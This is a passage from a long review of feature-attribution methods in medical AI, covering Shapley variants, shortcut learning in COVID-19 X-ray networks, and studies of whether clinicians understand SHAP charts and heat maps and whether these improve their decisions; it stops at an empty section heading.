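
Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk of kidney disease for people with hypertension and 10% for everyone else, and does not use smoking. Half the population smokes. Hypertension affects 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers, so the average prediction is 20%. A smoker with hypertension has a predicted risk of 30%, and the attributions must account for the extra 10 points. If only her smoking is known, the conditional prediction is 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 10 = 26%. The versions then give:

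| Version of the Shapley value | Smoking | Hypertension |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0 | 10 |
| Conditional, both orders | 3 | 7 |
| Conditional, smoking first | 6 | 4 |
| Conditional, hypertension first | 0 | 10 |

If smoking causes hypertension, the third line credits smoking with the risk it produces through hypertension, even though the model does not use the smoking field.

The last two lines use the same model and data, and differ only in which feature somebody has declared to be the cause. The method therefore needs a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects, and it cannot test whether the arrows are correct. The 6 points also have a causal meaning only if nothing else leads people both to smoke and to develop hypertension. If stress did both, some of the effect attributed to smoking would be due to stress. According to the preprint, a diagram of all the relevant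 variables is rarely available for clinical prediction models, which may have hundreds of features.

Even a correct causal diagram would not solve the insulin problem. These methods still divide the model's output among its features, and the kidney model's output depends on insulin. They can shift credit from one feature to another that causes it, but they can't shift it to diabetes, which is not one of the model's features. If researchers had the full diagram and data on diabetes, they could estimate the effect of insulin or smoking on kidney disease directly, without explaining a prediction model.

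### Finding shortcuts in COVID-19 radiographs

Attributions are more reliable when the question is only about the model. A hospital can find out whether a network relies on a marker at the edge of an X-ray without knowing what causes pneumonia, as long as it knows that the marker doesn't.

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many research teams reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. The teams had often trained these networks on positive images from one source and negative images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, a 2020 preprint published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee investigated what such networks had learned.

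Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* explains that the original teams had generally published instructions for building their models but not the trained models, so the researchers trained their own networks in the same way. The first dataset combined 112,120 negative X-rays from one American hospital with 408 positive ones, mostly taken from figures in scientific papers and other web sources. The second combined 96,270 negative and 1,596 positive X-rays from the region of Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the first dataset did very well on new images from the same sources, but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the first dataset, although their positive and negative images came from the same region.

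To find out why, DeGrave and colleagues drew heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also often highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows, and the edges of the image, none of which shows disease.

The team then edited X-rays to test what the maps suggested. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. In another negative image, they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to appear in positive images. The table shows the results for the paper's examples.

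| Edit | Change in log-odds of COVID-19 | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|
| Positive image gets the negative image's marker | −5.63 | Divided by about 280 |
| Negative image gets the positive image's marker | +13.85 | Multiplied by about a million |
| Shoulders in a negative image moved to the top corners | +6.57 | Multiplied by about 700 |

As a control, they made 1,000 similar edits with randomly chosen patches of the same size. In each case, at most four of the random edits had a larger effect in the same direction.

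The edits are stronger evidence than the maps, since they show directly that the markers changed the output. This matters even more because the impossibility theorems apply to integrated gradients. But the team used the maps to decide where to look, and an X-ray has far too many regions to test every possible edit.

DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the networks' performance came from genuine signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of it disappeared in new hospitals, and that some of the rest probably came from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as the patient's position. They did not measure how much came from these shared shortcuts, so "a minority" is an inference. A network can do well when tested at a new hospital and still rely on a shortcut that exists there too.

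### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to look for differences between the image sources, but an engineer checking an ordinary hospital model may have no particular shortcut in mind. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested whether attributions would help such an engineer.

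They planted shortcuts in hand X-rays used to estimate bone age, in knee X-rays and in photographs of dogs. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background. They added the tag, for instance, to the hand X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on a shortcut if adding that shortcut to other images changed more than 85% of the predictions to the associated category. For comparison, they trained clean networks, for which the figure was below 10%. They then compared the heat maps of the two kinds of network, using plain gradients, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, another gradient method.

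The maps could reveal the tag and the stripes when the team knew to look for them and used images that contained them. They were less effective for the blur, which has no distinct shape to highlight. On images without the shortcut, the maps did not reliably distinguish a network that relied on it from a clean one. This is partly unavoidable, since a map cannot highlight a tag that is not in the picture. But an engineer who does not suspect the tag has no reason to look for images that contain it.

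The maps also highlighted shortcuts in networks that did not use them. A highlight over a hospital tag is therefore a reason to edit the image and run the network again, as DeGrave and colleagues did, before discarding the model.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some saw SmoothGrad maps, others saw a different kind of explanation, and a control group saw only the predictions. Without a warning about possible shortcuts, none of the explanations helped people detect them. With a warning, the only one that helped was a method that tests a network for a concept the user names in advance, and only when the shortcut was visible. (Whether clinicians notice shortcuts in medical images is a separate question.)

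The negative result may not apply to every method. The experiment did not include Grad-CAM, LIME or SHAP, and *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this.

More recent methods are designed to rely less on someone noticing an odd heat map. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) criticises most earlier analyses for examining images one at a time and assuming that people can see the shortcut. Its method, OSCAR, uses attribution maps to find and measure suspicious regions automatically. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) looks for several groups of shortcuts in the same model, using chest X-rays, tissue slides and photographs of skin. Such methods can direct an auditor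 to part of an image, but someone still has to decide whether what is there has a medical meaning. A chest drain, for example, really does indicate that the patient has had a collapsed lung, but it is a shortcut for a network meant to find untreated ones.

*RoentMod* (2025) generates modified X-rays to see how a network responds. This resembles the marker experiment, but software makes the edits, so it can also test changes that would be hard to make by hand. As with counterfactual X-rays, the software may also alter other parts of the image.

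A hospital could also track how heat maps change across its patient population. Chapagai and colleagues found that their convolutional network's maps were less concentrated on the chest at the second American hospital than at the training hospital for five of six findings, and in Vietnam for four of ten. A monitoring system could detect such a shift, but the hospital would have trouble knowing how to respond. Across those ten findings, the network's average AUC rose from 0.83 at the training hospital to 0.89 in Vietnam, perhaps because the Vietnamese images had more accurate labels. An alarm based on the maps could therefore have sounded where the network appeared to be performing better.

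## How clinicians read attributions and whether they accept them

Attributions can only help in a hospital if doctors and nurses can read them. Researchers who study this measure four things that are easy to confuse:

| | Meaning | Usual measure |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | The person can say correctly what the attribution means | Test questions, or the person's own rating |
| Satisfaction | The person finds the explanation clear, complete and useful enough | Ratings of the explanation |
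| Trust | The person is willing to rely on the system | Agreement with statements about the system |
| Acceptance | The person follows the advice | How often she agrees with it, or how far she changes her own decision |

Clinicians can understand an attribution chart, like it, trust the model and accept its advice without making a better decision. Suppose a model wrongly rates a patient as safe to send home, and the chart correctly shows that a normal lactate lowered the predicted risk. A doctor who understood and liked the chart, trusted the model and sent the patient home would score highly on all four measures. A colleague who noticed that the model did not account for the patient's laboured breathing and kept him in hospital would make the better decision but score lower on trust and acceptance.

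Many studies don't test whether people understand the explanations. In *Explainable AI for Equitable Nurse Scheduling*, a hospital study from July 2026, 82 of 156 nurses regularly looked at SHAP explanations of a scheduling system. Nurses who looked more often were more satisfied, but nobody checked whether they read the charts correctly. Nurses who were already satisfied may also have been more willing to look.

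Most of the evidence comes from small groups of clinicians. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) found 31 evaluations of explanations for clinical decision support, which typically had few participants and used methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to ask clinicians what they wanted. For *What Clinicians Want*, they interviewed ten intensive-care and emergency clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto. They asked the intensive-care staff to imagine an alarm for cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about.

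The clinicians wanted to know which features had caused the alarm, so that they could compare these with their own judgement and justify their decisions to colleagues and patients. They also wanted to know how certain the prediction was, how the patient's condition had changed, and what they could do next. An attribution provides only the first of these. Even a correct attribution can be useless. Tonekaboni and colleagues point out that highlighting a patient's age does not help if doctors would act the same way at any age.

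The clinicians also expected the important features to match established medical practice. They wanted plausible explanations, but a plausible explanation could still be unfaithful if it did not show that the model relied on a shortcut.

These ten already knew about clinical AI, so others may want less detail. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a May 2026 review, describes two studies whose participants wanted to understand the output and had no interest in the model.

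Simple charts can also make doctors suspicious. Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, showed Dutch clinicians a SHAP bar chart, a counterfactual explanation and a set of short rules. Most preferred the bar chart because they could take it in at a glance, but one found such a simple account of a complex decision "not believable". Röber and colleagues also worry that a simple chart that agrees with a doctor's expectations may strengthen a mistaken belief.

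### Reading a SHAP chart

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed twelve cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and an internist in Germany and showed them a prototype that predicts decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, from seven blood values. Each participant saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP chart, a table of counterfactuals, and a rule that gave thresholds for two blood values. Twelve of the fifteen ranked SHAP first.

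Seven participants had trouble with some part of the SHAP chart, although the interviewers had briefly introduced each explanation. Some did not understand the axis labels or units, and one cardiologist said he did not know what a SHAP value was. A short explanation cleared up the confusion, which is understandable because such charts use two kinds of scale. The label beside a bar may give potassium in millimoles per litre, while the bar's length shows how much potassium changed the predicted risk.

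A nurse wanted the chart to include normal ranges, which would prevent a more serious misreading. As with the lactate in intensive care, a heart patient's NT-proBNP (a substance the heart releases under strain) could be far above normal but below the clinic's average, so its bar would point towards lower risk. A doctor who took the baseline to mean "normal" would conclude that the result was healthy.

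Other participants asked for trends. One said he could learn little from an 83% risk alone, but would call the patient immediately if the risk had risen tenfold.

Some of the praise seems to credit the chart with information it doesn't contain. When the interviewers asked what each explanation revealed about the reliability of the prediction, nine participants responded positively about SHAP. Eleven also made positive comments about its effect on their trust. But SHAP divides a prediction among the input variables in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong. Haas and colleagues themselves considered the model unfit for clinical use, and it had been trained on a dataset of only 173 observations. Participants could not have learned either fact from the bars in the chart.

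Ten participants said the chart matched their own clinical judgement. Two senior cardiologists had checked the example for plausibility beforehand, so the interviews could not show whether anyone would have noticed a misleading chart. Participants were less pleased when the two-value rule matched their expectations, and the internist said, "I already knew that."

### When the features mean nothing to the doctor

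Clear units and normal ranges do not help if doctors cannot interpret the features themselves. Clinicians had this problem with a tool being developed for people with lung cancer. It is meant to detect cachexia, a potentially fatal loss of muscle and often fat, from scans before symptoms appear. In a study published in December 2025, researchers showed 13 clinicians in Austria, Italy and Germany a SHAP output for an imaginary patient. The features were measurements of organs and tissues, such as the pancreas, a hip muscle and the fat of the torso.

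Seven of the clinicians had said that an explanation was essential, and four that it would be nice to have. Seven said they knew the features in the SHAP output and five said they knew some of them, but further questions showed that several knew little more than the names. Ten said they could not use the explanation to judge whether the recommendation was valid. The two who could were nuclear medicine specialists, who work with such scans but have no direct contact with these patients.

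So the doctors who would have to explain the result to a patient could not use the reasons for it. Having the specialists pass on the explanation might not solve this, because one specialist expected colleagues to read only the conclusion of a report.

SHAP can only attribute a prediction to features that the model uses, so developers partly decide who will understand the explanation when they choose the inputs. They could add up the attributions of several muscles and report the total as "muscle". An oncologist would find this easier to interpret, but she would still need to know whether the patient's muscle was low for his age and build, and whether he was losing it.

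### From a chart to a sentence

Suppose a heart clinic's model predicts a 62% risk of decompensation for a patient, compared with an average of 40% for the clinic. SHAP returns these attributions, in percentage points:

| Feature | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP | 5,200 pg/ml | +15 |
| Creatinine | 1.8 mg/dl | +6 |
| Haemoglobin | 10.5 g/dl | +4 |
| Sodium | 139 mmol/l | −3 |

A cardiologist with a full waiting room might prefer a sentence: "Her predicted risk is 62%, above the clinic's average of 40%, mainly because her NT-proBNP is 5,200, which is far above normal and twice last month's value; she is probably retaining fluid, so examine her today and consider more diuretic." Much of this sentence does not come from SHAP:

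| Part of the sentence | In the SHAP output? | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 62%, above the average of 40% | Yes | The model |
| Mainly because her NT-proBNP is 5,200 | Yes, as a reason for the prediction | The attribution |
| Far above normal | No | The laboratory's reference range |
| Twice last month's value | No | Her earlier records |
| Probably retaining fluid | No | Medical knowledge, to be confirmed by examining her |
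| Examine her today and consider more diuretic | No | Treatment guidelines and clinical judgement |

The additions make the sentence useful, but they can be wrong even if every attribution is right. NT-proBNP also rises when the kidneys work poorly. If the patient's kidneys are working poorly because she is already taking too much diuretic, the recommended change is wrong. The sentence also omits how often patients with a 62% prediction actually get worse, and SHAP can't provide that figure.

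The cardiovascular staff saw a similar danger in the counterfactuals. One counterfactual showed a lower risk at a higher haemoglobin level, and a cardiologist warned that this might prompt someone to give a transfusion, which would be the wrong step.

### The blood-transfusion experiment

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested how clinicians respond when a system adds a clinical interpretation. The participants were 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They read six short patient descriptions, and for each one they made a decision, saw the system's advice and decided again. The advice was either the result alone, the result with SHAP, or the result with SHAP and a clinical interpretation. The researchers balanced the order of these three forms so that practice or tiredness would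 not favour one of them.

They measured acceptance by the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the advice as a share of the distance she could have moved:

$$\text{weight of advice} = \frac{\text{final decision} - \text{first decision}}{\text{advice} - \text{first decision}}$$

Suppose a surgeon would order two units of blood and the system recommends six. If she then orders four, the weight is 2/4 = 0.5. It would be 0 if she stayed at two and 1 if she ordered six.

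The table also shows questionnaire totals, where higher is better. (Except for usability, the figures for all participants are approximate, because they combine the averages of separate groups.)

| | Result alone | With SHAP | With SHAP and interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, all participants | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Medical departments | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Surgical departments | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
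| Emergency departments | 0.43 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Trust, all participants | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Satisfaction, all participants | 18.6 | 27.0 | 31.9 |
| Usability (0–100), all participants | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

The interpretation raised acceptance further, by about as much as SHAP had. Participants did not find the fuller versions more complex, and they were less inclined to call the system too inconsistent, although explaining a prediction does not make a system more consistent.

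Trust, satisfaction and usability were correlated with acceptance, but they cannot stand in for it. In the surgical departments, trust rose by about six points, slightly more than in the whole group, while the change in the weight of advice was small enough to be chance. These doctors came to think better of the system without clearly changing what they did. (There were only about 20 of them, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.)

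It is also unclear how much SHAP contributed to the highest scores, because nobody received the interpretation without the chart. Clinicians may mainly have liked getting an explanation in words. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a method that removes one feature at a time, among medical students and the general public. Participants said they understood Occlusion-1 better and trusted it more. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear advantage was for Occlusion-1 as text over SHAP as a chart.

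### Whether more acceptance is good

A higher weight of advice is good only if the advice deserves it, and the weight is the same whether the advice is right or wrong. Let *d* be the distance between a doctor's first decision and the advice, and *w* the weight she gives the advice. If the advice is exactly right, her final error is (1 − *w*)*d*. If her first decision was right, it is *wd*. Suppose one or the other is always right, and the advice is right in a share *p* of the disagreements. If the disagreements are all equally large, her average error is

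$$d\,\bigl[p(1-w) + (1-p)w\bigr]$$

Raising *w* reduces this error only when *p* is above one half. With a distance of four units of blood, a weight of 0.50 gives an average error of 2 units whatever *p* is. At a weight of 0.73, the error falls to about 1.4 units if the advice is right in 80% of disagreements, but rises to about 2.4 if it is right in 30%. Doctors can't tell which of these applies from the system's overall accuracy, because that includes all the easy cases in which they and the system agree from the start.

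A useful explanation would lead clinicians to give more weight to good advice and less to bad advice. The experiment shows that the interpretation made the advice more persuasive. To show that it also helped clinicians tell good advice from bad, the researchers would have to compare how much weight clinicians gave to right and wrong advice.

Explanations do not always persuade clinicians. *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, 2022) found that healthcare providers gave more weight to advice that came with an explanation. But in a 2023 experiment, physicians who estimated patients' chances of survival gave similar weight to advice with and without an explanation. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2023) found that adding an explanation did not significantly improve satisfaction, trust or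 understanding. The studies used different tasks and explanations, so the transfusion result may not apply to other decisions.

### Agreeing with wrong predictions

One study of preferences did include wrong advice. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked ten specialists in infectious diseases or emergency medicine in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each specialist saw ten real cases with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a small decision tree that imitated the model near that patient, and a Bayesian network (a readable model that links the features by probabilities).

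Doctors rated SHAP the easiest to understand and the most helpful for the decision. Infectious-disease specialists preferred it in 72% of their answers, while emergency doctors preferred it in only 44% and chose the tree in 36%. One emergency doctor said the tree resembled the flowcharts he already used in his head. *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, a user study from July 2026, also found that clinicians rated attributions above counterfactuals and rules for trust, understanding and influence.

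Bergomi and colleagues chose cases so that half of the predictions were wrong, and the specialists in Pavia knew that some were. They still agreed with 86% of the predictions. Across 100 judgements, they must have accepted a wrong prediction at least 36 times out of 50, even if they accepted every correct one.

Bergomi and colleagues see a risk of automation bias, which means following a machine's advice when it is wrong. They suggest that SHAP's simplicity may encourage this, while a decision tree takes more effort and may prompt more critical thought. Two specialists who thought aloud spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 on each tree. But the specialists saw all three explanations before saying whether they agreed, so we can't tell from their answers which explanation influenced them. The study also had no group that judged the cases without explanations.

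The agreement may also look worse than it was. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and some of these patients were probably borderline cases. The specialists also always saw the five correct predictions first, so they could gain confidence in the system before it began to fail.

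## Whether attributions improve clinical decisions

An attribution improves clinical decisions if clinicians who see it alongside a prediction decide better than clinicians who see only the prediction. Researchers have to check this separately for cases in which the model is right and cases in which it is wrong, because the total can rise for a bad reason. Suppose a model is right about 80 of 100 patients, and doctors make the following numbers of correct diagnoses with its help:

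| Doctors see | Model right (80 patients) | Model wrong (20 patients) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The prediction alone | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| An attribution that makes every prediction more convincing | 77 | 5 | 82 |
| An attribution that exposes errors | 72 | 10 | 82 |

Each attribution adds two correct diagnoses. But the hospital might then use the model on a ward where it is right about only 50 patients in 100. If doctors respond to right and wrong predictions as before, they would diagnose 65 patients correctly with the prediction alone, 61 with the convincing attribution and 70 with the attribution that helps them spot errors.

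Few experiments compare advice with and without explanations, both when the advice is right and when it is wrong. In the Prescience experiment, everyone who saw the risk estimate also saw the factors behind it, and the blood-transfusion researchers did not compare responses to right and wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit from explanations, but only for cases where the advice was correct. When advice is always correct, anything that makes doctors agree with it more often will raise their accuracy.

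### A trial with deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, JAMA, 2023) reports a randomised trial that made both comparisons. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer supply enough oxygen or clear enough carbon dioxide. Each description included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the failure, and more than one could be responsible.

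Clinicians assessed two cases without AI, to measure their unaided accuracy. In six others, they also saw a model's predictions. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps with these predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. The predictions came from a standard model, trained to be reasonably accurate, in three of the six cases and from deliberately biased models in the other three. The trial's entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists one biased model for each disease. For example, the biased pneumonia model gave patients aged 80 or over a high probability of pneumonia.

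The clinicians were right in 73.0% of their assessments without help. The table shows how many percentage points their accuracy rose or fell with each kind of help, and the range of effects reasonably consistent with the data (the 95% confidence interval).

| Predictions from | Heat map | Change in accuracy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | No | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model | Yes | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
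| Biased model | No | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model | Yes | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The 4.4-point gain is the combined effect of the prediction and the map. The map's share is 1.5 points, the difference between the first two rows, but the ranges in those rows overlap so much that this could easily be chance. With the biased models, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not (calculated before rounding). This difference was not statistically significant either, with a range from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

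The trial therefore doesn't rule out that heat maps help a little, but they didn't prevent most of the harm, since clinicians who saw them still lost 9.1 points with the biased models. The figures also show no sign that the maps made bad advice more persuasive, which some researchers had feared.

The trial compares sound and faulty models, which is not quite the same as comparing right and wrong predictions. A standard model makes some mistakes, and a model that rates pneumonia as likely in everyone over 80 will sometimes be right.

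### Why a visible fault did not warn clinicians

This trial gave the heat maps a good chance to prove useful. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the researchers had trained the biased pneumonia model to predict age and then presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. Its maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, instead of the lungs. These maps were faithful but implausible, in the terms used earlier, so a clinician could in principle see that something was wrong. A shortcut inside the lung would have been much harder to spot. Even so, some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it.

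According to Jabbour, a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is communicating. A clinician who notices that the colour is in an odd place must also know that it marks where the model found its evidence, which may not be where the disease is, and then guess what the model could have found in a collarbone. The map shows a location, but it doesn't show that the problem was the patient's age.

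Even a doctor who worked out that the model used age might not realise it was useless, because pneumonia is more common in old people and a doctor could reasonably take age into account. The model was useless because it had learned to recognise age and nothing else about pneumonia, and one patient's map cannot show that. An engineer who compared fifty of its maps would probably see the pattern, but a clinician looks at one patient at a time.

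Odd-looking maps are also common with good models. Saporta and colleagues found that Grad-CAM often missed the area radiologists had outlined, even when the network recognised the finding correctly. A clinician who rejected every prediction with an odd-looking map would therefore reject many correct ones.

Finally, a clinician who distrusts the prediction still has to make the diagnosis, and the map gives her no better estimate to use instead. She has to rely on her own judgement, which was right 73% of the time in this trial, after already reading that the probability of pneumonia is high.

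According to the university's article, regulators had hoped clinicians would catch such faults by reviewing a model's reasoning. The US Food and Drug Administration had asked developers to make that reasoning as transparent as possible. The trial is evidence against relying on clinicians' review as a safeguard, at least when they receive heat maps for a handful of cases.

### Fifty-one studies of medical images

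Many more studies have appeared since the trial, but most are small. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which people evaluated explanations of AI for medical images. The search covered work up to November 2025. Attributions were the most common kind of explanation, used in 37 studies. Ten or fewer clinicians took part in 33 of the 51 studies. The reviewers rated 31 studies at high risk of bias and only eight at low risk, but they automatically gave the high rating to any study with fewer than ten clinicians. (Their counts for the three levels of risk add up to 52, not 51.)

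The table shows the direction of the results in studies that measured each outcome explicitly.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive | Mixed | No effect | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Safety | 6 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Some of the 23 positive results for decisions may come from the AI's predictions rather than its explanations, because the reviewers accepted comparisons with clinicians who had no AI. In one of their examples, neurosurgeons' accuracy rose from 82.5% to 88.5%, and nearly all of that rise came before they saw an explanation.

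Explanations improve safety here if they stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two studies had positive results, but neither used an ordinary attribution. In one, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis. In the other, 16 clinicians saw similar earlier cases instead of a highlighted image. In a third study, coloured maps did not improve the accuracy of 16 orthopaedists. A fourth had mixed results, with six clinicians becoming more confident in both right and wrong predictions when they saw scores for visual features and matching examples.

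Of the two negative studies, the one from Pavia had no group without explanations, so it cannot show that explanations did harm. The other, which gives better evidence, tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer with increasingly detailed explanations, from a confidence score to maps of the tumour's location. The clinicians' diagnoses were less accurate with the detailed explanations than with the simplest version of the AI, and their trust did not change.

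Ud Din and colleagues also describe an experiment they had to exclude because people, not software, had designed the explanations. The 92 radiologists in it made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, and they relied on wrong suggestions just as much when they saw heat maps, with or without numerical descriptions of the finding. Hand-made explanations avoid the technical faults of attribution methods, so a more faithful method might not have helped these radiologists. Another excluded study tracked doctors' eyes and found that they did not look at explanations more when the AI's advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

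The reviewers conclude that similar cases, counterfactuals and explanations in clinical concepts show more promise than heat maps. They may be right, but the evidence is weak. Their strongest study for counterfactuals had 118 participants who were not medical experts, and it measured outcomes such as trust and satisfaction. The reviewers also regret the absence of randomised controlled trials in this field. None of the 51 studies they reviewed had more than 118 participants, so the JAMA trial, with 457, cannot have been one of them.

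### Neurosurgeons before and after the heat map

In the neurosurgery study, *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, two thirds of them still in training. The neurosurgeons had to distinguish glioblastoma, the most aggressive form of the brain tumour glioma, from lower-grade gliomas. For each of 25 MRI scans, they gave their own answer, saw the model's answer and could change theirs, and then saw a heat map and could change it again. The researchers chose SmoothGrad to make the heat maps because it did best of 16 attribution methods on their tests of faithfulness. They published enough detail to separate right predictions from wrong ones.

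The neurosurgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% unaided, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and the map. The gain from adding the map was small enough to be due to chance. The model alone scored 88.0% on these scans, about the same as the neurosurgeons with both aids.

The breakdown below shows how the decisions changed, based on the published counts. The percentages pool all 759 decisions, so they differ slightly from the averages per person.

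| Correct decisions | Model right (670 decisions) | Model wrong (89 decisions) |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 576 (86%) | 50 (56%) |
| With the prediction | 612 (91%) | 42 (47%) |
| With the prediction and heat map | 616 (92%) | 43 (48%) |

The prediction helped the neurosurgeons when it was right and misled them when it was wrong, but the map had very little effect in either case. After seeing the map, they changed 13 decisions, nine for the better and four for the worse. Where the model was wrong, the net gain was one decision out of 89. Ud Din and colleagues correctly warn that 31% of the changes prompted by the map were mistakes, but that percentage represents only four decisions.

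The order of the steps may have reduced the map's effect, because people who have just given an answer twice may be reluctant to change it. But clinicians in the JAMA trial saw the map together with the prediction, and the map made little difference there too.

Jin and colleagues explain the result by noting that the maps did not describe any clinical features or give reasons that would help a doctor recognise a wrong prediction. A neurosurgeon can already see where the tumour is, and a bright patch over it is compatible with either grade. To judge the model's answer, she would need to know what the model had detected there, such as dead tissue or a particular pattern of contrast.

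Many participants also had little interest in the maps. Before each map, the researchers asked whether they wanted an explanation, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of scans. They were more likely to want one when they disagreed with the model, when an explanation would have been most useful.

### Explanations in everyday practice

The review's main evidence from a working hospital comes from an emergency department that used a model with Grad-CAM maps to find signs of COVID-19 pneumonia on chest X-rays. Ud Din and colleagues report that the 45 physicians did not change their diagnoses, although the model was accurate. This may be too strong, because in the original study's survey of physicians (Carlile and colleagues, 2020), about a fifth of the responses indicated that the tool had affected a decision. Neither account separates the effect of the maps from that of the predictions.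 Physicians who ignore a prediction have little use for its explanation, so a null result would be stronger evidence about the tool as a whole than about the maps.

Attributions have also made little difference outside imaging. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) describes two studies of British general practitioners who used QCancer, a formula that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. In the first, seeing the estimate changed how inclined the doctors were to refer a patient in 26% of cases, but reversed their decision in only 3%. In the second, a chart showing the weight of each factor did not make them use the estimates more. The researchers took the weights directly from the formula, so an unfaithful attribution method is unlikely to explain this result. They suspected that the doctors had found the chart hard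 to understand.

In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, intensive care doctors chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. They used the patient's data alone, the data with information from other doctors, an AI recommendation, or a recommendation with an attribution. According to Rago and colleagues, the attribution had no benefit over the recommendation alone.

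### Why averages can mislead

An average effect near zero could mean that explanations do nothing, or that they help some people and harm others. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues looked at the effect on individuals in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (2025). Nine sonographers and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of fetuses from ultrasound images, first unaided, then with a model's estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. They judged 65 images at each stage. The explanations used heat maps and example images to show which parts of the ultrasound resembled parts of training images from fetuses of known age.

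The average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 with the model's estimate and to 14.3 when an explanation was added. The second improvement was not statistically significant. Some participants did better with explanations and others did worse. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and on 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with the model on every image at both stages.

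Participants who said the explanations had helped tended to be the ones who improved. This is more encouraging than the findings of studies in which people's opinions of an explanation were unrelated to its effect on them. However, nothing the researchers knew in advance, including age, experience and attitude to AI, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital could not use these results to decide which staff should see explanations. With ten participants, the study could easily have missed such a predictor.

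Nicolson and colleagues also measured whether people relied on the model at the right times. They counted reliance as appropriate if a participant followed the model when its estimate was better than their own, or ignored it when its estimate was worse. By this measure, a model that is off by ten days is still worth following for someone who is off by thirty. Appropriate reliance rose from 65.8% to 69.2% with explanations, a difference that could be due to chance. When participants misjudged the model at this stage, they ignored a better estimate more than twice as often as they followed a worse one.

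In this study, participants more often relied on the model too little than too much. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so most participants would have done better by copying its estimates. The researchers point out that the task was unfamiliar, since sonographers normally measure a fetus instead of judging its age by eye. One might have expected this to make them defer to the model more. By the end, participants were slightly more confident in their own estimates but less comfortable with the idea of using such software in their work.

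### Insulin doses with deliberately faulty explanations

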